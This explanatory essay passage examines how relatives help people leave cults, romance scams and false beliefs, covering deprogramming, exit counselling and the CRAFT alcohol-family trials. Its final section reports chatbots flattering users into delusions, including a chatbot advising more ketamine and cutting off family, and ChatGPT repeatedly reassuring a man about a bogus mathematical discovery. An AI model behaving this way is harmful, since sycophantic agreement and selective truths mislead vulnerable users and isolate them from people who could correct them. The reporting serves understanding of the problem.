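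High turnover can make almost any remedy look effective. If 60% of members leave within two years, at a steady rate, about 37% of the remaining members leave each year. Parents who plead with their daughter for a year would have a better than one in three chance that she would leave, even if the pleading did nothing. The chance is probably lower if she has already stayed for years, because the members most inclined to leave have already gone.

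### What former members say about leaving

According to a *Book Review* (1991) of his study, the sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left three such groups with 45 who were still members. He found that departures tended to follow time away from the group, a close relationship that competed with it, or the realization that the group was not achieving its aims or that its leaders did not live by their own teaching. In a further analysis, Wright and Elizabeth Piper concluded that parents' disapproval explained who left better than any other factor.

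That result is encouraging for relatives, but it relies on people's own accounts, and current members have a reason to describe their families as tolerant. Relatives can also disapprove of a group without being confrontational. Parents, for example, can object to it and still call their child every week.

The groups' reaction to family visits also suggests that the visits sometimes worked. In *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement*, Langone reports the recollection of an early activist, Henrietta Crampton, that in the early 1970s parents could sometimes simply visit a group and talk to their children. After some parents persuaded their children to leave, the groups began to block contact with families. Losing contact left some parents desperate enough to use force.

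### Forced deprogramming and voluntary exit counselling

Ted Patrick, a Californian official, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, after a group called the Children of God took an interest in his son and nephew. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes the practice. Parents or hired deprogrammers seized the member, drove to a place they had prepared and held the member there. They then talked about the group for days, and some insulted its leader or beliefs. Szimhart estimates that he took part in more than 300 interventions, perhaps 10% of them forcible, so he knows the practice firsthand but also has a stake in how it is portrayed.

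Some deprogrammings were less violent than the practice's reputation suggests. Steve Dubrow-Eichel studied a five-day attempt to persuade a Hare Krishna member to leave the movement, and saw coercion only at the first encounter. He was surprised at how rarely the deprogrammers confronted the man after that.

Lawsuits ended deprogramming in North America. In 1991, a team tried and failed to deprogram a young adult, Jason Scott, and he sued them. He also sued the Cult Awareness Network because one of its contacts had given his mother a deprogrammer's name, and the network went bankrupt.

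By then most practitioners had moved to exit counselling, in which the member can stop at any time. A parent or spouse first contacts a counsellor, who asks how the member has changed since joining. If nobody can show that the group is doing harm, the counsellor does not proceed. Otherwise the counsellor spends two days or more teaching the family about the group, and the family plans a meeting with the member. Some families ask the member openly. Others surprise the member with the meeting or have the counsellor turn up at a social event as if by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the counsellors' own objections to deception.

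The meeting can last three or four days. The counsellor presents the member's involvement as a problem for the whole family and brings documents, recordings and often a former member, who can answer questions about the leader and whose example shows that people survive leaving. CultNews' *Schenzhen International Symposium on Cultic Studies 2010*, a practitioner's account, points out that no member will sit through days of talk for a stranger, but many will do it out of respect for their family. In the formula's terms, the counsellor supplies most of the recognition and the family supplies most of the reason to listen, whereas the son in Singapore had to supply both.

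Kent and Szimhart describe one such case in detail. In 1993, an Australian named Rick Larsen hired Szimhart and a colleague to talk to his wife of more than 20 years, who had changed her name to "Xanthe" and moved more than 2,000 miles to follow a small group called the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. She left the group, and the couple wrote a book about it. Families seldom write books about failed attempts, so published accounts probably make success look more common than it is.

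The evidence on success rates is weak. Langone (2005) estimates that about 60% of people left their groups after deprogramming, based on his own survey and a 1988 study by the sociologist David Bromley. His survey covered 94 parents who answered a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults. Of the 62 children whom deprogrammers had held by force, 39 stayed out and 23 went back, though six of those later left.

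Very few of the 62 would have left by chance in the same week, but at the rate of departure in Barker's study, about 23 would have left anyway within a year. Bromley also found that most successes involved people who had only just joined or had already begun to drift away, who were also the most likely to leave without help. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, which compared 50 current and former members, similarly found that length of membership differed between those who went back after deprogramming and those who left in various ways.

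Surveys of former members are a worse guide, because they miss people who stayed members after deprogramming failed. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former members and found that those who had been deprogrammed took 14 months on average to recover, compared with 24 for the rest. But they found their respondents through the network of parents and activists that supported deprogramming, and 71% had been deprogrammed. In a later survey of 301 people from 101 groups, 13% had been deprogrammed and 60% had left without any intervention.

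There are no results from controlled studies of exit counselling either. Counsellors have put their own success rate at 75% to 80%, which presumably counts only the meetings that took place. If half of the families who contact a counsellor can get the member to a meeting, and 80% of those meetings succeed, the overall success rate would be 40%. Kent and Szimhart admit that researchers have "only the vaguest ideas" about what makes an intervention work.

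Failed attempts to help can also do harm, at least when they involve force. Groups taught their members to expect persecution, so being kidnapped by their own parents confirmed what the leaders had said. Many of those who escaped from their parents returned to the group more committed than before.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Parents who hired deprogrammers generally believed that the group had brainwashed their child, who therefore couldn't decide to leave. Many psychologists and psychiatrists agreed, but most sociologists did not. The clinicians relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who according to Barker condemn their groups more strongly than people who left voluntarily, while the sociologists often interviewed current members, who had reasons to sound content. Wright found almost no accusations of brainwashing among his 90 respondents, but he had chosen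 people who left voluntarily.

The sociologists argued mainly that the technique, if there was one, hardly worked. It failed with nine guests in ten, and most of those who did join left within two years, which they said doesn't resemble mind control. They also pointed out that recruits, unlike the prisoners of war on whom the theory was based, could leave. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims*, which takes the sociologists' side, describes the other side's reply that affection, guilt and group pressure could replace physical force and even work better. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) put the clinicians' case to the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*, but the association declined to endorse the report because it lacked scientific rigour.

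A forged manual made the argument harder to settle. It circulated in several countries in 1976 and 1977, with instructions for deprogrammers to starve their targets, keep them awake and have sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union and at least two academics believed it was genuine. Kent and Szimhart link the forgery to the Church of Scientology.

Barker's figures seem to rule out an irresistible technique, but not manipulation, since a scam email that fools one reader in a thousand is still a scam. The figures also describe the average recruit, while a worried family is usually dealing with someone who stayed. A group may be much better at keeping members than at recruiting them, because once people have settled in, leaving means losing their friends, home and purpose. The part of the sociologists' case that is useful to relatives is that members do change their minds, often without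 an expert's help.

### Fraud victims who keep paying

The victim of a long scam is in some ways like the member who stayed. For *The Online Dating Romance Scam* (2016), Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan interviewed 20 victims, most of whom found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Many compared it to a death. Some would not accept that they had been scammed, or could not separate the person they had loved from the criminal who invented him, and this left them open to a second scam. Most had found no good way of coping, because their friends and families did not understand. A son who proves that his mother's fiancé doesn't exist is therefore asking her to accept the loss of the relationship as well as the money.

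Money already lost can make a warning less effective even on someone who believes most of it. Suppose a man has $50,000 on a fake platform, which demands $10,000 to release it. His son persuades him that there is a 70% chance it is a scam. By the man's own reckoning, the payment is still worth making:

0.3 × 50,000 − 10,000 = 5,000

The father has no reason to stop until his son convinces him that the chance the platform is honest is below 20%. Instead of arguing about the platform, the son might do better to suggest that his father ask it to deduct the $10,000 from his balance. A scammer will have to make an excuse, because there is no real balance to deduct it from.

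A persuader can also discredit a warning in advance. Suppose the man expects his family to object to 80% of scams and 20% of sound investments. An objection then quadruples his odds that an investment is a scam. But if his online friend has told him that jealous relatives object to anyone who gets rich, he may expect his family to object to 80% of both, so he learns nothing from an objection. If the friend predicted the objection in detail ("your son will look it up on a government website"), he may even trust the friend more. Groups that warned their members about deprogrammers benefited in the same way.

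After a confrontation, the target may also keep paying in secret, as happened in the Singapore case, and the scammer may become the only person still pleasant to talk to. How often this happens is unknown, and there is little systematic evidence on what relatives of fraud victims find effective. The parents of cult members in Langone's survey disagreed about what helps. Some thought nothing would, others recommended deprogramming as early as possible, and a third group advised staying in touch, building trust and challenging the child respectfully when the moment was right. A few said their child had come home after a failed deprogramming, apparently moved by the parents' desperation.

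### A trial with the families of drinkers

The closest thing to a proper test of the gentle approach comes from alcohol treatment. In *Engaging the Unmotivated in Treatment for Alcohol Problems* (1999), William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan recruited 130 people who were worried about the drinking of a relative or friend who had refused treatment. The researchers randomly assigned these 130 people to one of three kinds of counselling, each with 12 hours of planned sessions.

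| Counselling | What relatives learned to do | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT) | Change how they responded to drinking at home, and suggest treatment at a good moment | 64% |
| Johnson intervention | Hold a family meeting to confront the drinker | 30% |
| Al-Anon | Join a support group for the families of drinkers | 13% |

*The Community-Reinforcement Approach* explains the method that did best. The therapist works with the relative and never meets the drinker. The relative looks for ways the household unintentionally rewards drinking, removes them, and rewards sobriety instead. A wife might stop phoning her husband's office to say he has flu, and plan something he enjoys for the evenings when he is sober. She also prepares what to say the next time he seems open to help. Relatives who succeeded needed four or five sessions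 on average.

The comparison is a little unfair to Al-Anon, which aims to help the relatives themselves, not to get anyone into treatment. Relatives' well-being improved about equally in all three groups.

The 30% success rate for confrontation includes the roughly 70% of families who prepared for the meeting but never held it. Among those who held it, 75% got the drinker into treatment. These successes account for 22.5 of the 30 percentage points, so the families who backed out must have had a success rate of about 11%, close to Al-Anon's. The families who went ahead may have been closer, or the drinker's state more alarming, so we can't conclude that the others would have done as well if they had held the meeting. But the gentler method may have done better in large part because most people can bring themselves to use it.

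Later trials broadly support CRAFT, though with smaller effects. *Community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT)* counts eight controlled trials among the families of drinkers and drug users, and reports that the American trials found CRAFT two to three times as effective as other approaches. In a German trial, CRAFT nearly quadrupled the odds of entering treatment compared with a waiting list, although the true multiple could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 12.

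CRAFT seems to work less well in ordinary clinics. In *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, 18 Danish treatment centres offered it as part of their daily routine. Three months later, 29% of the relatives who had attended group or individual sessions said the drinker had entered treatment. Only 60% of the people in the trial replied. If none of the drinkers whose relatives didn't reply entered treatment, the rate falls to about 17%.

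Drinking is a different problem from manipulation. A drinker knows that he drinks, and usually has hangovers and quarrels to remind him, whereas the target of a scam may think life has never been better. A scammer, unlike alcohol, can also respond when a relative changes her behaviour. The trial counted people who entered treatment, not people who changed a belief, and there is no equivalent clinic for someone in love with a scammer. CRAFT's lessons about timing may still carry over. The father in Singapore turned to his son at the kind of moment CRAFT teaches relatives to wait for, but the son's warning failed anyway. No one has tested whether a relative trained in CRAFT would have managed better.

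### When a chatbot feeds a false belief

Since 2025, journalists and researchers have described people who developed extraordinary beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who had started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, the people best placed to object. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by such episodes, has documented almost 300 cases.

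The paper also models a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires and talks to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Even this user can become confident of something false. This can still happen if the chatbot is prevented from making false statements, or if the user is told that the chatbot flatters.

A simpler example shows how true statements can mislead. Suppose ten facts bear on a man's theory. Five of them each double the odds that it is right, and the other five each halve them. He starts 10% confident, and the chatbot mentions only the five in favour. His odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, so he is now 78% confident, although he has heard nothing false. A friend who tells him the other five facts can bring him back to 10%. If he trusts her less than the chatbot, so that each of her facts divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, he ends at 32%. If she only tells him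 that he sounds crazy, he still hasn't heard the facts against his theory.

In one well-known case, the missing evidence came from another chatbot. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was being honest with him, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

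Gemini had taken no part in the three weeks of mutual encouragement, and Brooks could ask it without facing a relative. But a second chatbot is an unreliable safeguard. If he had pasted in the whole conversation, or asked Gemini to help him develop the theory, it might have encouraged him too. People whose second chatbot also endorsed their ideas are less likely to have told a newspaper about their recovery.

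Sometimes the belief makes a prediction that fails, as happened to a woman in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. A companion can use such a prediction without attacking the belief, by asking beforehand what it would mean if it failed. This may not work, because believers are good at explaining why a prophecy failed.

Finding out that a chatbot was wrong doesn't necessarily end a person's attachment to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people harmed by these spirals, one of whom took their own life. The chatbots encouraged users' sense of their own greatness and spoke to them affectionately, and conversations with this kind of intimacy went on for a very long time. One participant, apparently aware of having been misled, still wrote to the chatbot that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn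 their back after one fight". A relative who presents the evidence may expect the person to feel relieved but find them closer to grieving, as families of romance-scam victims do.

This may be why people who have been through such an episode seek one another out. In the Human Line Project's groups, as on an exit counsellor's team, they can talk to someone who once believed something just as strange and doesn't think them stupid. No trial has tested whether the groups speed recovery, and members who find them useless presumably stop coming, so those who remain may give too favourable a picture. Some people in these episodes are psychotic or suicidal, and they need a doctor more urgently than they need to be talked out of their beliefs.

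All these accounts come from people who came forward, or whose families did, and some of those families are suing the companies. The accounts can't show how common the problem is or how often chatbots cause it. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide, but people who are already unwell may also talk to chatbots more. The role of relatives is especially hard to judge because an episode that a relative stops early never becomes a reported case. Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot said than memory is, but they leave out conversations with family unless the user typed them into the chat.
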